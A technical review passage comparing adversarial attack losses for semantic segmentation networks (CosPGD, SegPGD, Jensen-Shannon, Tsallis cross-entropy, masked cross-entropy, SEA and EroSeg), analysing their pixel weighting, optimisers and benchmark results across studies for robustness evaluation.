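$$L^{U} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z} e^{U_z}\,L_z$$

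where Z is the set of pixels and U_z is the uncertainty of the prediction at pixel z. They tried four measures of U. One was the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, and the other three used the gaps between the probability of the predicted class and those of other classes.

On a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes, all four measures gave almost the same results. The measure based only on the closest rival did worst overall, and entropy did slightly better than the others for an iterative sign attack. Maag and Fischer chose entropy for their later tests. The close results suggest that the exact shape of a smooth weight matters little, at least among weights that favour uncertain pixels.

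With natural logarithms, the entropy weight ranges from 1 for a certain prediction to K when all K classes are equally likely, so it never suppresses a pixel. In the three-pixel example, again with one rival class per pixel, it would reduce the most wrong pixel's share of the gradient from 58.6% to 44%, while CosPGD reduces it to 2.3%. The correct pixel's share would stay at 5.9%, because the extra weight goes mostly to the uncertain pixel in the middle.

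Maag and Fischer use a second, discontinuous scheme for confidently wrong pixels. It sets a pixel's loss to zero if the model gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%. They keep less confidently misclassified pixels in the loss because the gradients of other pixels could accidentally shift them back to the correct class.

Moving the jump away from the decision boundary can make it harmless. In the two-pixel example, the attack under this scheme raises the input value until A's margin reaches −1.4. The wrong class then has a probability of 80%, so A drops out of the loss and B's gradient lowers the value by one step. A's margin returns to −1.0, where the wrong class has a probability of 73%, and A re-enters the loss. From then on, the gradient reverses at every iteration, as it does with an ordinary mask, but A stays misclassified.

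## Bounded losses: Jensen-Shannon divergence and Tsallis cross-entropy

An attack can also reduce the influence of misclassified pixels by replacing cross-entropy with a loss that has an upper limit. Cross-entropy keeps growing as p_y approaches 0, but a bounded loss levels off, so its gradient shrinks toward zero. A pixel therefore loses influence gradually as p_y falls, with no abrupt change at the decision boundary.

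### The Jensen-Shannon loss

Croce and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It compares the predicted probabilities p and the one-hot label e_y with their average, m:

$$L_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+e_y)$$

Here D_KL(a‖b) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of a_k log(a_k/b_k) over the classes. Because the label has only one nonzero entry, the loss simplifies to a function of p_y alone:

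$$L_{\mathrm{JS}} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_y\log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\right]$$

It is 0 when p_y = 1 and rises to log 2, or about 0.69, when p_y = 0. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{JS}}}{\partial z_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y\log\left(\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}\right)\left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)$$

The last bracket is the cross-entropy gradient, so the rest of the expression acts as a pixel weight. As p_y approaches 0, the logarithm grows without limit, but p_y shrinks faster, so the weight goes to zero. The weight is 0.35 at p_y = 1, 0.25 at 0.4, 0.023 at 0.01 and 0.0005 at 0.0001. The true-class gradient, which is this weight times 1 − p_y, is largest at p_y ≈ 0.32.

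Englesson and Azizpour (2021) had earlier used the Jensen-Shannon loss to train on datasets with wrong labels, in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*. Their version allows unequal weights on the two distributions. It becomes cross-entropy at one extreme of the weighting and 1 − p_y at the other. Croce and colleagues use equal weights, which puts their loss between the two.

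### Why a vanishing gradient is a problem with a single label

Croce and colleagues warn that this property is undesirable in image classification, because confident wrong predictions produce almost no gradient and are therefore very hard to change. The warning applies most clearly to targeted attacks, which have to lower the loss computed against a target class whose probability usually starts near 0. If that probability is 0.001, the derivative for the target's logit has size 0.999 with cross-entropy but only 0.0035 with the Jensen-Shannon loss. An attack that steps along the raw gradient would barely move, while a sign-based attack would still take full steps unless the gradient rounded to zero.

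An untargeted attack on a single-label classifier does not have this problem, because it has already succeeded by the time p_y is close to 0. It doesn't benefit from the loss either, since the weight on a single prediction just rescales the whole input gradient and PGD takes the same steps as with cross-entropy.

Training is more vulnerable because it has to correct confident mistakes. Croce and colleagues tried their attack losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with a loss proportional to 1 − p_y, whose gradient also vanishes as p_y approaches 0. Its best test accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.29%, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven epochs.

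### Tsallis cross-entropy

TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, makes the rate at which pixels lose influence adjustable. Its loss for each pixel is

$$L_q(p_y) = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

For q below 1, the Tsallis cross-entropy lies between 0 and 1/(1 − q). As q approaches 1, it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is 1 − p_y, so maximising it over an image minimises the average probability of the true class.

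Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed the same formula for training with noisy labels, with 1 − q between 0 and 1. If a model gives a label a very low probability, the label may be wrong, so training should give that example less weight. In an attack, a very low probability for the correct label means the pixel is already misclassified, so it should also get less weight. Matyasko and colleagues extend the range to negative q, which further reduces the influence of misclassified pixels.

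Differentiating the loss shows how it weights each pixel:

$$\frac{dL_q}{dp_y} = -p_y^{-q} = p_y^{\,1-q}\left(-\frac{1}{p_y}\right) = p_y^{\,1-q}\,\frac{dL_{\mathrm{CE}}}{dp_y}$$

By the chain rule, the same factor, p_y^(1−q), multiplies the pixel's gradient with respect to both the logits and the input. At pixels with a low p_y, this factor is smaller for q < 1 and larger for q > 1. Using q > 1 might therefore suit a targeted attack, where p_y would be the target's probability.

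The factor is already part of this loss's derivative, which avoids CosPGD's uncertainty over whether backpropagation should differentiate the weight. The loss also rises whenever p_y falls, so no pixel's own gradient pushes it back towards its true class.

### Where the gradient peaks

The size of the true-class gradient is p_y^(1−q)(1 − p_y). The first factor is small for badly misclassified pixels and the second for confidently correct ones, so the peak lies in between. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

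$$\frac{1-q}{p_y} - \frac{1}{1-p_y} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_y^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at 1/2 for q = 0, 2/3 for q = −1, 3/4 for q = −2, and 4/5 for q = −3.

Matyasko and colleagues multiply the cross-entropy bounds by the new factor to get a lower bound on the length of the full logit gradient, then derive this result from that bound. They therefore call the result a proxy for the true peak. But it is exact if the wrong classes keep the same relative probabilities as p_y changes, because the length of the full gradient is then a constant times the true-class gradient.

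The table applies the losses to the earlier three-pixel example, in which the model labels only the first pixel correctly. It lists the size of each pixel's true-class gradient and its share of the total.

| Loss | p_y = 0.9 | p_y = 0.4 | p_y = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (q = 1) | 0.100 (5.9%) | 0.600 (35.5%) | 0.990 (58.6%) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 (16.3%) | 0.150 (72.7%) | 0.023 (11.0%) |
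| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.090 (26.5%) | 0.240 (70.6%) | 0.010 (2.9%) |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.081 (45.7%) | 0.096 (54.2%) | 0.0001 (0.1%) |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.073 (65.5%) | 0.038 (34.5%) | 0.000001 (0.0%) |

With q = 0, the factor is p_y, so the three pixels keep 90%, 40% and 1% of their cross-entropy gradients. The correct pixel's share of the total gradient more than quadruples, although its own gradient shrinks slightly. That pixel contributes more than the other two combined only at q = −2.

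Matyasko and colleagues describe a low q as emphasising high-confidence pixels, but even at q = −3, a pixel with a p_y of 0.9999 has a gradient about 800 times smaller than one with a p_y of 0.8. Like the cosine weight, the Tsallis factor cannot enlarge a confident pixel's gradient.

It is also unclear whether an attack should start with confident pixels. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* reports that attacking only correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 has little effect. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with less confident pixels and raises the confidence limit from 80% to about 98% by the third iteration.

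### Smooth losses can still oscillate

With Tsallis cross-entropy, a small change in a pixel's logits causes only a small change in its weight. In the two-class case with q = 0, the weight changes by at most 0.25 per unit of margin, compared with 0.385 for the cosine weight. The loss also avoids the cycle that masked cross-entropy caused in the earlier example, where the margins of pixels A and B moved in opposite directions. At q = 0, A still contributes +0.10 just after it flips, while B contributes −0.03, so the input value keeps rising and A stays misclassified.

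A lower q can create a different cycle in the same example. At q = −2, the more confident pixel B contributes slightly more than A at the start (0.033 against 0.030 in size), so the first step goes down, which lowers B's margin and raises A's. After another step down, the margins are almost equal, and A contributes slightly more. The attack then steps up and down between two input values, and the model keeps classifying both pixels correctly. Each step lowers the larger margin but raises the other, undoing the progress on that pixel.

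This cycle comes from emphasising confident pixels so strongly that the attack never concentrates on the pixel closest to flipping. It doesn't depend on any jump in the weights. Raising q ends the cycle. At q = −1, A's contribution is larger at both input values, so the attack moves up and flips A.

### Attacks with a fixed q

Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of q: −3, −2, −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. For each dataset, they chose the most robust of their models. For Cityscapes, this was a PSPNet trained with DDCAT, an adversarial training method for segmentation. For PASCAL-VOC and ADE20K, they used a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone and a transformer called Segmenter. Both came from Croce and colleagues, who had started adversarial training from robust ImageNet classifiers.

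Each 300-iteration APGD run used a technique from Croce and colleagues that starts with a budget of 2ε and reduces it to 1.5ε, then to ε. The table compares cross-entropy with the best fixed q for each score.

| Model | ε | Accuracy, q = 1 | Lowest accuracy | mIoU, q = 1 | Lowest mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.25/255 | 72.3% | 63.2% (q = −2) | 35.3% | 32.5% (q = 0) |
| | 0.5/255 | 43.0% | 27.8% (q = −1) | 21.0% | 14.7% (q = −1) |
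| | 1/255 | 17.8% | 4.1% (q = −1) | 7.2% | 2.0% (q = 0) |
| UPerNet, PASCAL-VOC | 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.8% (q = 0.5) | 65.5% | 64.9% (q = 0.5) |
| | 8/255 | 77.4% | 73.1% (q = 0) | 46.1% | 40.0% (q = 0) |
| | 12/255 | 52.4% | 31.5% (q = −1) | 22.9% | 10.2% (q = −2 or −1) |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 4/255 | 57.1% | 55.8% (q = 0.5) | 17.3% | 16.8% (q = 0.5) |
| | 8/255 | 39.9% | 34.5% (q = 0) | 9.3% | 7.8% (q = 0.5) |
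| | 12/255 | 20.3% | 9.8% (q = −1) | 4.0% | 2.1% (q = 0) |

Cross-entropy was never the best choice. No single value of q was best in all nine rows, but q = 0 was always close. Moving from cross-entropy to q = 0 lowered accuracy by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and choosing the best q for each row lowered it by only another 0.7. Setting q too low could make the attack weaker than cross-entropy, as on the UPerNet at 4/255, where q = −3 left accuracy at 90.0%.

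On the UPerNet and Segmenter models, the best q for accuracy fell from 0.5 to 0 and then to −1 as the budget grew. This fits Croce and colleagues' conjecture that ignoring flipped pixels is safer at larger budgets. On the Cityscapes model, however, the best q was lowest at the smallest budget.

Matyasko and colleagues also combined several fixed-q runs by selecting among their results for each image. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.3 points more than the best single q did. They conclude that different values of q expose different vulnerable pixels. However, the combination uses several times as many iterations, and repeated runs with the same q might also have found some of these errors. A comparison with an equal number of restarts at a single q would separate the effect of varying q from that of the extra iterations.

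### Raising q during the attack

TsallisPGD raises q steadily during the attack to get some of this benefit in a single run. Matyasko and colleagues compared six linear schedules, starting at −3, −2 or −1 and ending at 0.5 or 1. They ranked the schedules for each model and budget on validation images, separate from the test images, and averaged the ranks. The schedule from −2 to 1 had the best average rank, and they used it unchanged in all their final tests.

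The gradient peaks at a p_y of 0.75 at the start and 0.5 two thirds of the way through, and the peak approaches 0 at the end, where the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The objective changes gradually, with q rising by about 0.01 per iteration in a run of 300. The weight of a pixel grows by 0.9% per iteration if its p_y stays at 0.4, and by 4.7% if it stays at 0.01. By the end, badly misclassified pixels again have the most influence, which may help to keep them misclassified.

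The perturbation budget also shrinks during the run. If the schedule covers all 300 iterations, q is already about −0.2 when the budget reaches ε after 180 iterations. Lower values of q would therefore apply only while the perturbation is allowed to exceed ε, so the best schedule might be different without the shrinking budget.

Changing q also complicates APGD's step-size rule. For a pixel with a p_y of 0.4, the loss is 0.31 at q = −2 and 0.92 at q = 1, so the total loss can rise even if the image stays the same. APGD could treat this increase as progress and keep its steps too large, unless the implementation compares images using the same q.

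On the three models in the table, the schedule lowered accuracy by only 0 to 0.8 points more than the best fixed q. Cross-entropy's results for these models differ by up to 1.6 points between the fixed-q experiment and the final comparison, so gains of this size are uncertain. The schedule's clearer benefit is that an attacker doesn't have to tune q for each model and budget. The selection included no falling schedules, so it doesn't show that starting with confident pixels is better than ending with them.

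Matyasko and colleagues say their loss improves the optimisation, but they infer this from lower accuracy and mIoU. They analyse the size of each pixel's gradient but do not measure how much the input gradient's direction changes between iterations. Their fixed-q results suggest that smooth weights are not enough to make an attack strong. Cross-entropy weights all pixels equally throughout, yet at 12/255 on the UPerNet it left accuracy 18 points higher than q = 0 did. The difference must come largely from which pixels the loss emphasises, whether or not that emphasis also makes the gradient steadier.

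## Attack strength at an equal number of iterations

Matyasko and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of losses in their final tests of TsallisPGD. They compare it with five earlier losses, and every attack runs APGD for 300 iterations with a perturbation radius that shrinks during the run.

### Six losses with one optimiser

The tests cover seven models at three values of ε each, for 21 settings in total. Four of the models are PSPNets, two with no defence and two with DDCAT adversarial training, and they are tested at ε from 0.25/255 to 1/255. The other three are the more robust UPerNet and Segmenter models that Croce and colleagues trained, and they are tested at ε of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255.

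Matyasko and colleagues rank the attacks in each setting and average the ranks. The last two columns of the table are plain averages of their results over the 21 settings. In every column, a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Mean accuracy | Mean mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 39.5% | 17.9% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 32.2% | 14.5% |
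| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 31.0% | 14.3% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 29.8% | 13.7% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 29.2% | 13.3% |

Cross-entropy is clearly the weakest loss. The ranks exaggerate TsallisPGD's lead, because a lead of 0.1 points affects them as much as a lead of 10 points. The top three losses are within 0.7 points of one another in mean accuracy.

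Individual settings vary more. Each cell below gives accuracy and then mIoU, in percent:

| Model and ε | TsallisPGD | Masked | Jensen-Shannon | CosPGD | SegPGD | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 7.2 / 5.6 | 6.5 / 5.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 7.9 / 5.8 | 14.1 / 9.2 | 22.1 / 12.9 |
| Undefended PSPNet, VOC, 0.25/255 | 32.4 / 12.9 | 32.5 / 13.1 | 36.5 / 16.1 | 33.7 / 13.9 | 36.5 / 14.4 | 48.1 / 22.1 |
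| DDCAT PSPNet, Cityscapes, 1/255 | 4.1 / 2.1 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 3.8 / 1.8 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 12.4 / 5.8 | 16.2 / 6.4 |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC, 4/255 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 89.2 / 65.8 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.8 / 65.0 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 89.0 / 65.5 |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC, 8/255 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 73.0 / 39.1 | 77.2 / 45.8 |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC, 12/255 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 31.5 / 10.1 | 38.4 / 15.2 | 34.6 / 12.6 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 53.1 / 23.2 |
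| Robust Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 36.0 / 8.5 | 34.4 / 7.7 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 34.3 / 7.5 | 39.8 / 9.4 |

TsallisPGD had the lowest accuracy in 16 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13, counting ties. Masked cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy in the other five settings, which all involve PSPNets, three on Cityscapes and two on PASCAL-VOC. On the DDCAT Cityscapes model at 1/255, TsallisPGD came fourth. In the eight settings where TsallisPGD did not have the lowest mIoU, CosPGD had it four times, masked cross-entropy three times and SegPGD once.

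Many of these gaps are small enough to be noise. Croce and colleagues repeated their own attacks with three random seeds on the VOC UPerNet, and the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 0.4 points. TsallisPGD beats the best other loss by more than 0.4 points in three settings and trails it by more than 0.4 points in three. The best other loss changes from setting to setting and an attacker would not know it in advance, so this is a demanding comparison. TsallisPGD's main advantage is therefore that it is rarely far from the best.

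Masked cross-entropy is less consistent. At 4/255 on the three most robust models, it was slightly weaker than plain cross-entropy on one and at most 0.5 points stronger on the other two. At 12/255, it was among the three strongest attacks on all three models.

### Shrinking the radius during a run

Croce and colleagues adapted the shrinking radius from attacks under the ℓ1 norm. They had noticed that segmentation attacks sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss. Increasing ε eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so they concluded that the model's gradients were informative and that the search was failing.

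Their remedy is to start the attack in a larger ball and finish in the permitted one. For ε = 8/255 and 300 iterations, the attack spends 90 iterations with a limit of 16/255, 90 with a limit of 12/255 and 120 with a limit of 8/255. Each stage starts from the previous result, projected into the smaller ball. The first projection, for example, reduces a change of 14/255 in an input value to 12/255 and leaves a change of 3/255 as it is. Projection preserves the sign of every change, so the last stage starts with the direction the attack found in the larger balls. Some pixels may be classified correctly again after the ball shrinks, and the remaining iterations have to make the model misclassify them again.

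Croce and colleagues compared this scheme with one 300-iteration run at a fixed radius and with three 100-iteration runs from random starts. On the VOC UPerNet at 8/255 and 12/255, the shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss, and its advantage was largest at 12/255. They did not measure the gradient's direction, so it is unknown whether the scheme also steadies the attack.

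### An earlier comparison with a different ranking

In their main experiment, Croce and colleagues also gave every attack 300 iterations, but CosPGD did much worse. They tested six models at three values of ε each. The results for the robust VOC UPerNet show the pattern, again with accuracy before mIoU:

| ε | Class-balanced masked | Masked | Jensen-Shannon | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
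| 4/255 | 90.4 / 67.4 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 89.0 / 65.6 |
| 8/255 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 77.8 / 47.3 |
| 12/255 | 36.9 / 6.7 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 56.6 / 26.4 |

SegPGD left lower pixel accuracy than CosPGD in all 18 settings and lower mIoU in 17, with a tie in the other. Croce and colleagues counted masked cross-entropy as the best single attack on accuracy in 11 settings and the Jensen-Shannon loss in the other seven. The class-balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 settings, but it was often less effective at lowering accuracy, as at 12/255 here.

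However, the comparison was uneven despite the equal number of iterations. Croce and colleagues ran their own three losses with APGD and a shrinking radius, but ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain PGD, a fixed radius and a fixed step size. Their set-up otherwise seems comparable to the one Matyasko and colleagues used later, because accuracy at 12/255 was almost the same in both studies under the masked cross-entropy loss (31.5% in each) and the Jensen-Shannon loss (38.6% against 38.4%). When Matyasko and colleagues used the better optimiser, accuracy under SegPGD fell from 45.3% to 35.9%, and its gap to masked cross-entropy shrank from 13.8 points to 4.4. SegPGD and CosPGD both became stronger than the Jensen-Shannon loss.

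### The SEA ensemble

Because different losses did best in different settings, Croce and colleagues combined their three into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It runs a 300-iteration attack with each loss and keeps the most damaging results. For pixel accuracy, it selects the attack that lowers accuracy the most on each image.

Choosing an attack for each image is harder for mIoU, because a class's IoU depends on pixel counts over the whole test set. Changing the attack on one image alters both the numerator and the denominator of the IoU, and checking every combination of attacks and images is infeasible. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU, and repeats this until no switch helps, usually after five to ten rounds. The result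 may not be the lowest possible mIoU, but the search takes very little computation once the attacks have finished.

On the VOC UPerNet at 12/255, SEA lowered accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, compared with 31.5% and 6.7% for the best single attack on each score. SEA uses 900 iterations in total, so this comparison isn't at an equal number of iterations. But the gain seems to come more from the variety of losses than from the extra iterations. When Croce and colleagues gave each of the three losses 500 iterations, scores at 8/255 and 12/255 fell by only about 0.1 points. Masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss together lowered accuracy to 29.4% at 12/255, and adding the class-balanced loss lowered it by another 1.3 points.

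Croce and colleagues also compared their attacks with ALMA prox, which Rony and colleagues published in 2023. ALMA prox looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. On 160 VOC images, it performed about as well as SEA against an undefended model. Against a robust model, masked cross-entropy reached the 99% target on every image with a perturbation of at most 32/255, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images, even though it ran for 500 iterations and masked cross-entropy ran for 300.

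All three parts of SEA need useful gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA could overstate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients, because it has no gradient-free attack like the one in the standard ensemble for image classifiers.

### Why CosPGD's rank changed

The weaker optimiser explains why CosPGD and SegPGD trailed the newer losses. Both used the same optimiser, so SegPGD's advantage over CosPGD more likely comes from the function that turns logits into pixel weights.

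Agnihotri and colleagues define the cosine weight with softmax, but Croce and colleagues write it in their appendix with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which acts on each logit separately. Croce and colleagues say no code was available, so they wrote their own version from the CosPGD paper and personal communication with its authors.

Softmax and sigmoid can give very different weights. Suppose a pixel's logits are 8, 6 and 4. With softmax, the weight is 0.99 if the first class is the true one and 0.13 if the second is. With sigmoid, all three values are close to 1, and the weight is 0.58 in both cases. The attack then gives this pixel the same weight whether the model classifies it correctly or not, as plain cross-entropy does. Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the softmax weights unchanged but changes the sigmoid weights to 0.86 and 0.49.

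Agnihotri and colleagues tested both versions on the robust VOC UPerNet by modifying the SEA code to run one loss at a time with APGD. The table combines their results at 12/255 and 300 iterations with those of the other two studies. (They label the score mean accuracy, but the values match the pixel accuracies elsewhere.)

| Attack | Plain PGD, Croce and colleagues | APGD, Agnihotri and colleagues | APGD, Matyasko and colleagues |
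|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD with sigmoid | 56.6% | 47.4% | Not tested |
| CosPGD with softmax | Not tested | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% | 35.9% |

Putting the 56.6% in the sigmoid row is an inference, because Croce and colleagues give the sigmoid formula but do not state outright that they used it in the experiment. Switching from plain PGD to APGD lowers SegPGD's figure by 9.4 points. The same switch lowers CosPGD's figure by 9.2 points if the plain PGD result came from the sigmoid version, and by 22 points if it came from the softmax version, which supports the inference. Croce and colleagues cite the 2023 preprint of CosPGD, so they may have taken the sigmoid from an earlier description of the attack, but this is conjecture.

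Both versions of the weight vary smoothly with the logits, so smoothness cannot explain the difference of almost 13 points between their results. The sigmoid version's 47.4% is closer to the 53.1% that Matyasko and colleagues found for cross-entropy than to the softmax version's 34.6%. We would expect this if the sigmoid version's weights barely distinguish correct pixels from misclassified ones.

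For each image, Croce and colleagues kept the iterate with the highest loss, which may also have hurt CosPGD's results. If that loss included the cosine weight, they could have kept an earlier, weaker iterate, because the weighted loss falls again once a pixel is badly misclassified. They do not specify which loss they used, so this too is conjecture.

Step size is a less likely explanation. Croce and colleagues chose step sizes through a small search at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other budgets. Their steps ranged from 13% of ε at 12/255 to 82% at 0.25/255. Fixed steps as large as 82% of ε could easily make an attack oscillate, but SegPGD used the same steps. Agnihotri and colleagues used a step of 0.01, about a third of ε at 8/255. They also tested steps from 0.005 to 0.1 on an undefended DeepLabV3 and found CosPGD fairly insensitive to step size as long as the step did not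 exceed ε. In their SegFormer tests at an ε of 2/255, which is smaller than the 0.01 step, CosPGD still left the lowest mIoU after 100 iterations (1.37%, against 2.19% for SegPGD and 3.30% for PGD).

Differences in the models tested do not explain the conflicting results either. CosPGD's original tests mostly used undefended models at 8/255, but Croce and colleagues found SegPGD stronger even on an undefended UPerNet. Matyasko and colleagues found CosPGD stronger on two undefended PSPNets, where it left lower accuracy and mIoU than SegPGD in all six settings. Across all their tests, CosPGD left lower accuracy than SegPGD in 17 of 21 settings and tied in one.

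Even with the softmax weights, CosPGD has little advantage over SegPGD on the most robust models when both run for 300 iterations. In Agnihotri and colleagues' own tests on the VOC UPerNet, SegPGD reduced both accuracy and mIoU slightly more at 4/255. At 8/255, accuracy was 72.8% under CosPGD and 72.9% under SegPGD, but SegPGD reduced mIoU to 38.7%, compared with 39.5% for CosPGD. At 12/255, accuracy was 1.2 points lower under CosPGD, but mIoU was 1.4 points higher. Matyasko and colleagues also found that CosPGD reduced accuracy more and mIoU less than SegPGD at 12/255.

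In another experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a UNet that they had adversarially trained with PGD. After 100 iterations, its mIoU was 6.38% under both PGD and SegPGD, and 6.29% under CosPGD. The undefended UNet's mIoU was 3.60% under PGD, 1.55% under SegPGD and 0.01% under CosPGD. CosPGD's large margins therefore come mainly from undefended models, where mIoU is already low under every attack.

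### Short runs and long runs

CosPGD has a clearer lead over SegPGD in shorter runs. Agnihotri and colleagues recorded these accuracies on the VOC UPerNet at 12/255, with APGD throughout:

| Iterations | CosPGD with softmax | SegPGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.3% | 58.1% | 2.9 |
| 30 | 42.1% | 48.3% | 6.3 |
| 100 | 36.0% | 39.3% | 3.4 |
| 300 | 34.6% | 35.9% | 1.2 |

At 16/255, CosPGD's lead was almost ten points after 30 iterations and 3.4 after 300. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the faster progress to CosPGD's smoother gradients. But they did not measure gradient stability on this model, and the two attacks also emphasise different pixels, so the table does not show whether smoother gradients or the difference in emphasis caused the faster progress.

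The number of iterations matters most when ε is larger than the budget used to train the model. Croce and colleagues trained this UPerNet at 4/255. At that budget, its accuracy under CosPGD was 88.5% after both 10 and 300 iterations.

A short test can badly overstate the robustness of models with weaker defences. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the DDCAT PSPNet on PASCAL-VOC at 8/255. After ten iterations, its mIoU was 23.0% under CosPGD, 25.4% under SegPGD and 26.9% under ordinary cross-entropy. With 300 iterations at the same ε, Croce and colleagues reduced the mIoU to 3.2% even with their weaker version of CosPGD, and to zero with SEA. The differences between losses at ten iterations are small compared with the effect of the extra iterations. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that DDCAT's published robustness results were invalid because its attack code assumed pixel values between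 0 and 1 when they ranged from 0 to 255.

The best optimiser also depends on the number of iterations. Against the undefended DeepLabV3 with cross-entropy, plain PGD left an mIoU of 10.7% after three iterations, while APGD left 13.7%. After 100 iterations, APGD was the stronger attack, leaving 5.1% compared with 7.0% for PGD. APGD starts with steps as wide as the ε ball and has almost no time to shrink them in three iterations.

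EroSeg, the attack that starts with low-confidence pixels, is designed for short runs. According to *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026), EroSeg left a lower mIoU than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and a region-based attack called RP-PGD at every length from 3 to 50 iterations. The tests used undefended DeepLabV3 and PSPNet models on PASCAL-VOC at 8/255, and mIoU under EroSeg fell below 3% by the tenth iteration.

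That figure is not clearly better than CosPGD's earlier results. Agnihotri and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 0.69% for CosPGD after ten iterations on DeepLabV3 and 0.41% on PSPNet, with the same dataset, backbone and ε. EroSeg's lead may therefore depend on how its developers ran the other attacks. Their listed settings include α = 0.001. If this is the step size, ten steps can change an input value by at most 0.01, less than a third of ε, while CosPGD's usual step size allows that much change in one step.

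EroSeg also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels a weight of 0.3. This weighting suits an attack on mIoU, much as class balancing does, because 20 of the 21 VOC classes are foreground. The comparison includes no accuracy scores, which might rank the attacks differently.

### Attacks as training tools

EroSeg's developers designed it for adversarial training, and they trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet on two datasets with each of the five attacks. They then measured mIoU under 10-step PGD, 20-step PGD and an attack with the margin loss. The table averages their 12 results for each training method:

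| Attack in training | Mean mIoU, 3 training steps | Mean mIoU, 7 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| SegPGD | 27.8% | 30.1% |
| CosPGD | 28.6% | 31.7% |
| RP-PGD | 29.8% | 32.7% |
| EroSeg | 30.9% | 34.0% |

A higher number here means a more robust model. EroSeg leads the next-best method by just over one point in each column. CosPGD training was hardly better than PGD training, and SegPGD training was worse. Both attacks are usually stronger than PGD, so a stronger attack does not automatically produce a more robust model.

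Agnihotri and colleagues got mixed results with three training steps. Under 100 iterations of CosPGD, a UNet trained with CosPGD had an mIoU of 30.6%, compared with 7.3% for SegPGD training and 6.3% for PGD training. For DeepLabV3, mIoU was about 13% with all three training methods.

The EroSeg training results also come from attacks with few iterations. On PASCAL-VOC, DeepLabV3 trained with seven-step EroSeg had an mIoU of 39.9% under 10-step PGD and 26.6% under 20-step PGD. The 13-point drop from ten extra iterations suggests that the attack had not converged, so measured robustness might be much lower with 300 iterations, and the ranking of the methods could change.

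### CosPGD in a large benchmark

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses CosPGD to compare 76 segmentation models, not to compare attacks. A model's reliability score is its lowest mIoU under PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD with 20 iterations. The score therefore requires at least one of the three attacks to be strong enough, but CosPGD need not be the strongest. The score does not include the masked, Jensen-Shannon or Tsallis losses.

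Almost all the models failed completely under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which left too little variation to study how reliability relates to other properties. The benchmark's developers found ℓ2 attacks more informative.

The stated reason for the limit of 20 iterations is that this was enough to compare models in earlier work. The limit is reasonable for undefended models, whose mIoU is near zero by then, but less safe for robust ones. On VOC at 12/255, the UPerNet model's accuracy under CosPGD was 45.7% after 20 iterations and 34.6% after 300, so a 20-iteration test would overstate its robustness by about 11 points.
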